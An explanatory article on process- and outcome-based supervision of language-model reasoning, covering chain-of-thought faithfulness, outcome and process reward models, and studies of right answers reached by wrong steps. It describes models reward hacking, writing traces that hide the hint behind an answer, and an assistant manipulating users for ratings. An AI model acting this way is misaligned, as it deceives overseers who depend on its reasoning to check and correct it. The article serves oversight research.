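# Process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI reasoning: what overseers can observe

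## Written steps, internal computation and two ways to supervise a model

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model, the kind of AI program that produces text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution or course of action. A model usually does better on a hard question if it first writes out some working, which researchers call its chain of thought or reasoning trace. This can run from a few lines to many pages. An overseer (the person or program that judges the model's work, in training or in use) can therefore mark the answer, read the working, or do both.

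The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" circulated in blog posts and informal talk before Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used them in an experiment, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They warned that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that the written steps need not represent it. How much an overseer can learn from reading the steps depends on how closely they match that reasoning.

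### How a model writes its trace

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in the whole sequence so far, runs it once through its network and puts out a single further token. That token goes on the end of the sequence, and the cycle starts again with the longer text, until the answer is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write one cycle as

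Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's prompt, Sₖ is the text after k cycles, M is the computation the network performs on that text, and ⊕ means "append". One pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation. The model can complete longer calculations by writing down intermediate results for later passes to use. Only the text carries over between passes. Models do store earlier results to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text.

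Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to a person shut in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and before each wipe they can add one word to the board. They would write down partial results, do several sums in their head and write only the total, and perhaps use private abbreviations. Someone who read the board afterwards would learn what the person needed to carry from one ten-second period to the next, but much less about what they thought during each period.

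The same text can come from different computations. Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One program could get 42 from all the earlier numbers by multiplying them in pairs from the two ends and adding the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Another could use a known formula that needs only the last number and, at this point in the sequence, multiplies it by 3. A third could store the list and copy it out. All three would print the same line. Levy and colleagues also describe a program that prints 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtracts ten from each number before using it. The program can still use these numbers correctly, but they mislead anyone else who reads them.

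These toy programs show only that the text does not determine the computation that produced it. But they do make clear that a model cannot avoid some unwritten reasoning, meaning computation inside the network that solves part of a problem without appearing in the trace. The network produces every token through a pass that the trace does not record.

### Marking work and training on the marks

Supervision has two uses, which arguments about it often confuse. One is to judge finished work. For example, a developer can ask a model for a hundred solutions to the same problem, score them and show the user the best one, without changing the model. The other is to train the model on the scores, so that it writes differently in future.

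People can't read a hundred solutions to every problem, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record whether each solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels that record whether each step is right. The two differ in their labels, not in when they give scores. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues built also gives a score after every step, but that score estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer.

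In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied a PRM's step scores to get one score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give about 0.90, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the solution's score drops to about 0.09. They point out that for a wrong solution, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while step labels show where it is. For a solution with no mistakes, both kinds of label give the same information. But a checker that compares only final answers will miss a trace error, which is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct.

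Training on scores usually means reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes an unusually clear case of outcome supervision. The model R1-Zero received a reward if its final answer matched the known one or its program passed a set of tests. It received a further reward for putting its working between the right markers, but nobody scored what the working contained.

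R1-Zero generated 16 attempts at each question. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we count only the correctness reward of 1 or 0, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a mistake on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the good steps around it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are easy to compute where an automatic check exists, but don't show which step caused success or failure. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its traces became hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in a single solution. When training the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which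 slightly reduced performance.

A process reward gives more feedback because it scores every step, but step judgements are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. DeepSeek used neither an outcome reward model nor a process reward model (PRM) for its reasoning tasks because it had found such models open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs are often the better choice for picking among solutions to multi-step problems, provided reliable step scores exist. In reinforcement learning, they found that the advantage of PRMs is less clear and that outcome rewards can beat them.

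Public claims have confused the two uses. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, credits process supervision with training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That benefit may well be real, but Lightman and colleagues did not test it. They did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, and used process supervision only to train the reward model that scored them.

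### Two meanings of "process"

It is also unclear what such a reward would reinforce. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes imagines an AI trying to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI alternates between thinking and printing steps, labeled "Step 1", "Step 1.1" and so on, and people audit some of the printouts. Although the printouts look like a process, each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. It seemed to Byrnes "almost a shell game" to call this arrangement "process-based".

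"Process" can mean either the written steps or the computation in the network, and process supervision as researchers practise it supervises the written steps. A language model does only a single pass of unseen computation between one token and the next, and Byrnes allows that this might limit what can happen there. Still, rewarding a good step means rewarding text, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) raises the possibility that process reward models (PRMs) reward fluent sentences written after the model's answer is already settled, rather than the computation that settled it. Whether to supervise steps as a safety strategy is a separate question, which depends on what the model may do between approvals.

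### Valid traces and faithful traces

An overseer can ask whether the steps in a reasoning trace are valid, whether the trace includes the factors that determined the answer, and whether the model used the trace to reach that answer. A good result on any one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The expected trace uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the third side, √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Every step is valid. If the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may write the same steps but copy 32 into the last one and answer 32 cm, without mentioning the hint. A reader would attribute the error to careless addition, although the hint caused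 it. If the hint were correct, the model might copy 30 from it, and the trace would still give the wrong account of where the answer came from, even though every step was valid.

A faithful trace represents the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness and validity are different properties, and neither implies the other. For example, if a model miscalculates and writes down that miscalculation, its trace is faithful but invalid. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They grant that a faithful trace need not be sound (their word for valid), since a model can itself reason badly, but they later list soundness among four conditions they call jointly necessary. Their first position seems better. They are surely right, though, that faithfulness cannot require a record of every operation in the network. A trace only needs to identify the factors that mattered to the answer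 and correctly describe how they led to it.

### Prompt, trace and answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this idea into something closer to a measurement. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace (the chain of thought) and A for the answer, and draw the route that information should take:

P → C → A

The prompt shapes the trace, and the trace shapes the answer. The network also takes in the prompt afresh on every pass, including the passes that produce the answer, so a second route is always open:

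P → A

Information about the answer that travels this way bypasses the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley call this a shortcut, a term for any route to the answer that avoids the intended reasoning, such as following a hint or writing a program that fits only the visible tests. They set three requirements for a faithful trace.

*Sufficiency* means that the trace contains enough information to determine the answer. Formally, H(A|C), the entropy of the answer A given the trace C, is low. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. H(A|C) is 0 if the trace leaves a reader certain of the answer, 1 bit if it leaves two answers equally likely, and 2 bits if it leaves four equally likely. Jia, Benton and Easley measure it with a separate model as the reader, because the model that wrote the trace might find information in it that no outsider could.

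*Completeness* means that once a reader has the trace, the prompt tells almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P;A|C) is near zero. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the semicolon separates the two things. The quantity is a subtraction:

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C)

This is the uncertainty about the answer given the trace alone, minus the uncertainty given both the prompt and the trace. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer without affecting the trace, the difference is above zero because the prompt provides information about the answer that the trace lacks.

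*Necessity* means that the answer A depends causally on the trace C, so changing the trace changes the answer. Transcripts alone cannot establish this. One model might work out its answer from its trace, while another settles on an answer straight from the prompt and then writes a trace to suit. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls the first pattern a causal chain and the second a common cause, since the prompt produces both the trace and the answer. Trace and answer can agree every time in either pattern, so telling the patterns apart requires replacing the trace while holding the prompt fixed and checking whether the answer changes. The paper also allows for a full connection, in which both prompt and trace affect the answer, and for isolation, in which tampering with either makes no difference, as if the model had memorised the answer.

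### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and writes a reasoning trace for each. A reader who sees the traces but not the questions correctly identifies the model's answer in 95 cases. An experimenter then adds a hint to each prompt that points to a different option. In 40 runs, the answer changes but the trace stays the same, word for word. Finally, the experimenter removes the hints and has the model answer without a trace. In 10 runs, the answer differs from the original.

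The 95 is a high score for sufficiency, but how impressive it is depends on what the reader saw, because a trace that ends with "so the answer is B" is sufficient whatever comes before it.

The 40 hinted runs in which the answer changed but the trace did not test completeness. Whatever changed the answer in those runs acted through P → A. By the subtraction above, I(P;A|C) can never exceed H(A|C), so a trace that left no uncertainty about the answer would have to be complete. Jia, Benton and Easley call their three properties logically independent, which is a little too strong in that extreme case. Traces could do so well on sufficiency and so badly on completeness here because the two figures come from different sets of prompts. A reader shown the 40 unchanged traces would name the old answer, and be wrong, in at least 35 of them. Sufficiency on ordinary prompts therefore does not guarantee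 sufficiency on prompts that contain a hint.

Removing the trace changed the model's answer in only 10 runs and left it the same in 90, so the trace was rarely necessary. This is not suspicious on easy questions, where a single pass through the network may be enough, but it would be very surprising on problems too long for a single pass. The result also doesn't prove that the model made no use of the trace when it was present in those 90 cases. A model might use the written trace when it is available and reach the same answer another way when it is not. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that if tampering with the trace does change the answer, this shows that the model relies on the trace but not what else it relies on.

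*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with a trace. Deleting it tests whether the model needs it, while replacing it with a wrong one tests whether contrary text can override an answer the model had already formed. A model can keep its answer when the trace is deleted but change it when the trace is replaced, so the result also depends on the kind of tampering.

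## Grade-school arithmetic: right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). They measured trace error as well as the usual error in final answers. The dataset and model are now dated, but trace error is still a useful idea.

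GSM8K suited the comparison because its problems could supply either kind of feedback. Every answer is a whole number, which a program can check, and every problem comes with a step-by-step solution written by a person.

### How the models learned

In the most process-based variant, imitation, the model trained on the human solutions, including their steps. In the most outcome-based variant, reinforcement on final answers, the only human-written steps the model received were five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the model trained on the rest, however bad their steps were. This cycle ran for up to five rounds. Imitation used hundreds of tokens of human guidance per problem, while final-answer reinforcement used between one and four.

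In another variant, an outcome reward model (ORM) scored solutions in groups of 96, and the language model trained on the highest-scoring solution in each group. An ORM learns from final-answer labels alone, so this variant needed no more human input than reinforcement on final answers. Uesato and colleagues also tried a process reward model (PRM), which chose each step in turn from 96 candidates. They also ran some of these procedures on the imitation model.

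In the tests, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, a program chose the most common answer and returned a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, the program used a method called reranking, which counted each solution as a vote for its answer, weighted by the solution's score, and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

### Marking the first mistake

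Annotators saw the problem, GSM8K's own solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. All steps before the marked one counted as right, and the marked step and all later ones counted as wrong. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test.

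Uesato and colleagues used some of these labels to train the PRM. Because they had only 1,560 labelled solutions, far fewer than Lightman and colleagues later collected, they started the PRM as a copy of the ORM and trained it further. It is therefore not very surprising that the two performed similarly.

Uesato and colleagues used a separate set of labels to measure trace error. For each of ten models, annotators read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, with two annotators per solution. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. The study left out wrong answers because a program can catch those.

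### Similar answers, different traces

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Faulted by both annotators | Faulted by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Final-answer reinforcement | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Final-answer reinforcement | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
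| Reinforcement on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Imitation and final-answer reinforcement produced wrong final answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. Their reasoning traces differed much more, with a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation model's correct answers and 19.8% of those from final-answer reinforcement. Reranking with an ORM lowered these trace error rates to 4.4% for imitation and 12.4% for final-answer reinforcement. Reinforcement on ORM scores lowered the 12.4% to 5.5%.

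The trace error column averages the verdicts of two annotators, who agreed on 87% of solutions. Because most solutions had no mistake, two people marking at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.34. It was 0.915 on the training solutions, where the task was to find the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake, while a mistake behind a right answer can be a matter of opinion.

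Imitation led to fewer faulted solutions than final-answer reinforcement, whether one counts those that both annotators faulted or those that either did. But both annotators rarely faulted the same solution. After ORM reranking, they did so for about one in 200 solutions from the imitation model and about four in 200 from the final-answer model. The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% came entirely from solutions that only one annotator faulted; the share that both faulted rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%. It therefore seems safer to say that reinforcement on ORM scores reduced doubtful steps than to say that it reduced definite mistakes.

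The imitation model, which had better traces, also benefited more from being allowed to decline questions. When each model declined the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the imitation model's final-answer error fell about fivefold (from 14.1% to 2.7% with PRM reranking), while the error of the model trained on final answers fell only about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are more reliable, though they did not test this.

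### Two days in a day

In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask two times each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model trained on final answers multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

The answer and each multiplication are right, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would pass the solution. But the sentence joining the multiplications makes no sense, and a child trying to learn from it would be worse off. Training on final answers did nothing to discourage such a sentence, because the model was rewarded for answering 12 regardless of how it explained the answer. It's still hard to say that the model's method was wrong, because the problem does require multiplying the daily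 total by two days. The fault may lie only in the wording.

Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but they also printed five trace errors picked at random from the same model. In one, the steps give 1.6 litres as the amount of water a leaking boat takes on, but the final answer is 16, which is correct. In another, a baker has sold 65 crates of bread against a target of 120, and the problem is to find how many crates short he fell. The first step that the annotators marked wrong subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65, although 55 is the answer and no earlier step had produced it. The next step correctly subtracts 65 from 120 to get 55. The model may have worked out the answer before writing the steps, but a single transcript isn't enough to establish that. In a third example, the only fault marked was a blank line before the final answer, and Uesato and colleagues thought the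 annotator was wrong to mark it.

### Why a reward model trained on answers checked the steps

The ORM's predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. This is surprising because the ORM was trained on data in which every step carried the same label as its solution's final answer.

Part of this gap could come from the labels. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong only in the last step. The outcome labels mark all four steps as incorrect, while the step labels mark only the last. A reward model scoring an earlier step has no evidence of the later error, so its predictions will tend to match the step labels. But Uesato and colleagues also compared the labels on final steps alone, where there are no later steps to predict. There the two kinds of label differ only if the answer is right and the trace is wrong,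 and the ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more closely.

They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. The reranking results support this: reranking the imitation model's solutions with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so an ORM that checked only the answer should have had little effect on it.

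They did not expect the effect to be as strong in other fields. The effect depends on how much harder it is for a model to find the answer without the steps, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to look for right steps. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings could then learn to favour manipulation.

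Annotators judged only the text, and nobody altered a trace to see whether the answer would change, so a low trace error does not show that the traces were faithful to how the models reached their answers. Uesato and colleagues thought their warning about unseen reasoning applied particularly where a system might be concealing something. The imitation model also learned from GSM8K's solutions, and the annotators had a GSM8K solution in front of them as they marked, so some of its advantage may come from writing in the expected style.

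### When wrong reasoning pays

The condition that Uesato and colleagues relied on, that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, reappears as the main assumption of a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the chance that a solution with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that one with incorrect reasoning does. Let *p* be the share of solutions whose reasoning is correct. Under the group-based training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with a large enough group, the average weights are

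correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so rewarding answers also favours correct reasoning.

This is true on average, but not for every solution. When *p* = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, correct reasoning gets an average weight of about +0.61 and incorrect reasoning about −0.61. But each badly reasoned solution that reaches the right answer gets +0.82, the same as a well-reasoned solution that does. The theorem also treats all incorrect reasoning as a single category, although training would reward an invalid method that nearly always reaches the right answer as much as a valid one.

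Wen and colleagues found some evidence that the average effect is real. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on final answers. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was correct and a smaller model judged the reasoning correct too. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Results from small models on a wider range of puzzles are less encouraging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that final-answer rewards raised accuracy but did not reliably make the traces sufficient for the answer or causally important to it. A little training to imitate good solutions beforehand helped, much as it had in 2022.

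### Harder problems and guessable answers

Right answers come from wrong reasoning much more often when the problems are hard. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) turns Olympiad-level proofs into short-answer questions, such as which of six options correctly relates two expressions. A model can answer these correctly without being able to prove the result. When solutions also had to pass four checks on their steps, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 8% on this stricter test. The checkers were themselves language models, and the one for calculation errors matched human labels only 71% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but checker error is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall.

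In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning into six types. The solutions came from a small model trained on final answers. Some were lucky accidents, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the model generalised from a few cases to a rule that happens to be true. In a Miracle Step, the solution wanders or fails and then the correct expression simply appears.

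To find out where these expressions came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They think the model had probably memorised some answers in training, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Whether or not it had memorised them, the model often had some access to the answer without writing out a derivation.

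Larger models did this too. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever got right through unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also relied on unsound reasoning. These problems were chosen to be tricky, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Mang and colleagues then trained the small model on scores for its whole solution, using a checklist written for each problem. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

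The broadest recent count, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), examined eleven models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It classes guessing, searching, and assuming a formula and checking that it fits as invalid shortcuts. These shortcuts produced between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison) of a model's correct answers. In mathematics, 0.5% of all solutions to easy problems used a shortcut, compared with 38.3% of all solutions to competition problems. The findings of Uesato and colleagues may therefore be right for grade-school arithmetic but offer little guidance about harder mathematics.

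A shortcut can consist entirely of valid steps, so it is not the same as a trace error. In one of the main examples in Ren and colleagues' paper, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But every step is valid, and the matching product proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation. The solution's only failing is that it isn't evidence that the model can do that number theory.

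Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which is also doubtful. When checked against expert labels, their automatic judge missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. These error rates produce an undercount if shortcuts are common, as they were in the set the experts labelled, but an overcount if fewer than about 30% of solutions use one. The judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of clean solutions on easy problems, because it flagged hardly any solutions there, but nobody knows its error rate for each model.

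### Right answers mislead the checkers

The disagreement between annotators in 2022 suggested that wrong steps may be harder to notice when the answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested this directly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026). They took solutions to GSM8K problems and to harder ones, kept the correct answers, and corrupted the reasoning by shuffling the steps, deleting one, removing a fact from the question or making the argument circular. They then had nine reasoning models grade the altered solutions.

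All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at grading solutions. GPT-5 spotted the flaw in 51.6% of the spoiled solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, spotted it in 83.4%. On a subset of the GSM8K items, 195 people spotted it in 74.5%. One circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the basis for its answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, including credit for an equation that the solution did not contain.

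Some of these failures are debatable, because people did little better than chance when a step was missing, and a lenient teacher might forgive an obvious omission. Even a process reward model (PRM) trained specifically to check steps caught only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 93.8% of those with wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues experimented on four models whose internal workings they could alter. They took solutions with spoiled steps that a model had wrongly passed and replaced the model's internal representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one, leaving the written steps unchanged. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, which means the right answer had helped the bad reasoning pass.

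## Competition mathematics: step labels from people and from final answers

Uesato and colleagues found that a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) performed similarly, but they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with far more labels and with harder problems, from a collection of competition mathematics called MATH, and process supervision did clearly better. Their largest models were versions of the original GPT-4, and small models that anyone can download now do better on MATH, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But researchers still use the labels to train PRMs and as a standard of comparison.

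### Rating 800,000 steps

GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people rated each step. They rated a step positive if it was correct and made progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They rated doubtful steps neutral, such as those that were technically valid but poor suggestions, so that Lightman and colleagues could decide later how to treat them. The researchers counted neutral steps as correct, although counting them as wrong changed the results by less than a percentage point.

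To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. Lightman and colleagues showed them the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method. For most of the data collection, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues removed quality checks and unfinished work, then published the rest as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

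Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a PRM. Lightman and colleagues therefore ranked solutions with their best PRM so far and sent the labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which scored highly but ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these. The researchers repeated this process for ten rounds, retraining the PRM on the new labels each time. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

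This was a sensible way to spend money on labels, but the labellers saw few solutions with right answers. As a result, PRM800K has few examples of trace errors, the mistakes that checking final answers can't catch.

### Choosing one solution from 1,860

A solution's score is the product of the PRM's estimates for its steps, so a three-step solution with estimates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85. The product slightly favours short solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.99 each would score only 0.82, even though each step has a higher estimate than the weakest step in the short solution. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave almost the same accuracy.

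In the main test, GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept out of training. For each problem, each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The researchers then repeated the test with 100 solutions per question on exams published after GPT-4's training data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions.

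| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. A larger pool contains more correct solutions to hard problems, but also more wrong ones that the reward model scores highly. On the easiest problems, the ORM did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, while the PRM's performance stayed steady. In one hand-picked example, the PRM found a correct answer to a trigonometry problem that GPT-4 solved only about once in a thousand attempts. The PRM also made mistakes, such as accepting a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms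 when it repeats every 10.

The results on the newer exams make it unlikely that the PRM did better only because GPT-4 had already seen the MATH problems. However, the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's lead there reflects the ORM's poor performance on unfamiliar material.

These figures all measure whether final answers were correct. Lightman and colleagues did not measure trace error, so they did not show that the solutions their PRM chose had sounder steps than those the ORM chose. They also never used either reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment tests only how well a reward model selects from finished texts. It can't show whether the steps in those texts caused the answers, since the PRM's only input was the text.

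### The value of locating a mistake

Lightman and colleagues say the PRM does better because step labels locate the first mistake. This matters most on hard problems. Suppose that 95% of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong. Learning that one more is wrong provides only about 0.07 bits of information. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its position provides another 3.3 bits. An ORM isn't given that position, so it has to learn from many solutions what the wrong ones have in common.

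The main test did not compare the two kinds of label fairly, because the ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and on a random sample instead of the convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which they trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. One series learned from the large PRM's step labels, another from that PRM's label for the whole solution (correct only if every step passed), and the third from a check of the final answer.

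Step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, followed by the large PRM's judgments of whole solutions and then by final-answer checks. The comparison separates two advantages of process supervision. Step labels beat whole-solution judgments because they show where the mistake is. Those judgments probably beat final-answer checks because an answer check counts a badly reasoned solution as correct if its answer is right, and the large PRM often does not.

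The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between the two kinds of supervision. In that experiment, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had made roughly the same comparison.

### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd*, a method that researchers published in 2023, computes them from final answers instead. To label a step, a model starts from the end of that step and writes several continuations, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a quantity by random sampling. If *N* is the number of continuations, then

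soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / *N*

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. If a model writes eight continuations from step 3 of a solution and six succeed, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. With only eight samples, the soft label is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15.

Both labels measure how often this model succeeds after step 3, not whether the step is correct. If step 3 reads "12 × 15 = 170" and six of the eight continuations correct the product to 180 and finish correctly, this false step gets 0.75. A model can also succeed without correcting a bad step if it already has some access to the answer, as the model that produced Miracle Steps often seemed to.

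A correct step can score badly if the rest of the problem is hard. If the model reaches the right answer from it only one time in ten, there is a 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten has the same chance of getting each label, so no number of extra samples would distinguish the two steps.

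*Math-Shepherd* (2023) nevertheless reported gains. Reinforcement learning with rewards from its PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised it to 43.5%. The method became so common that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a PRM's step score as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct answer. A PRM that learns this probability predicts outcomes, even though it scores every step.

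### Finding the first wrong step

Alibaba's Qwen team discovered how much this matters when its own PRM performed worse than expected. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and gave each version two tests. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM chose one of eight solutions and a program checked that solution's answer. The other test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step or found no errors.

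ProcessBench scores a PRM by its F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. F1 is low if either accuracy is low. For example, one PRM passed 95% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but found the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 7.7, while an ordinary average would be about 50.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
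|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
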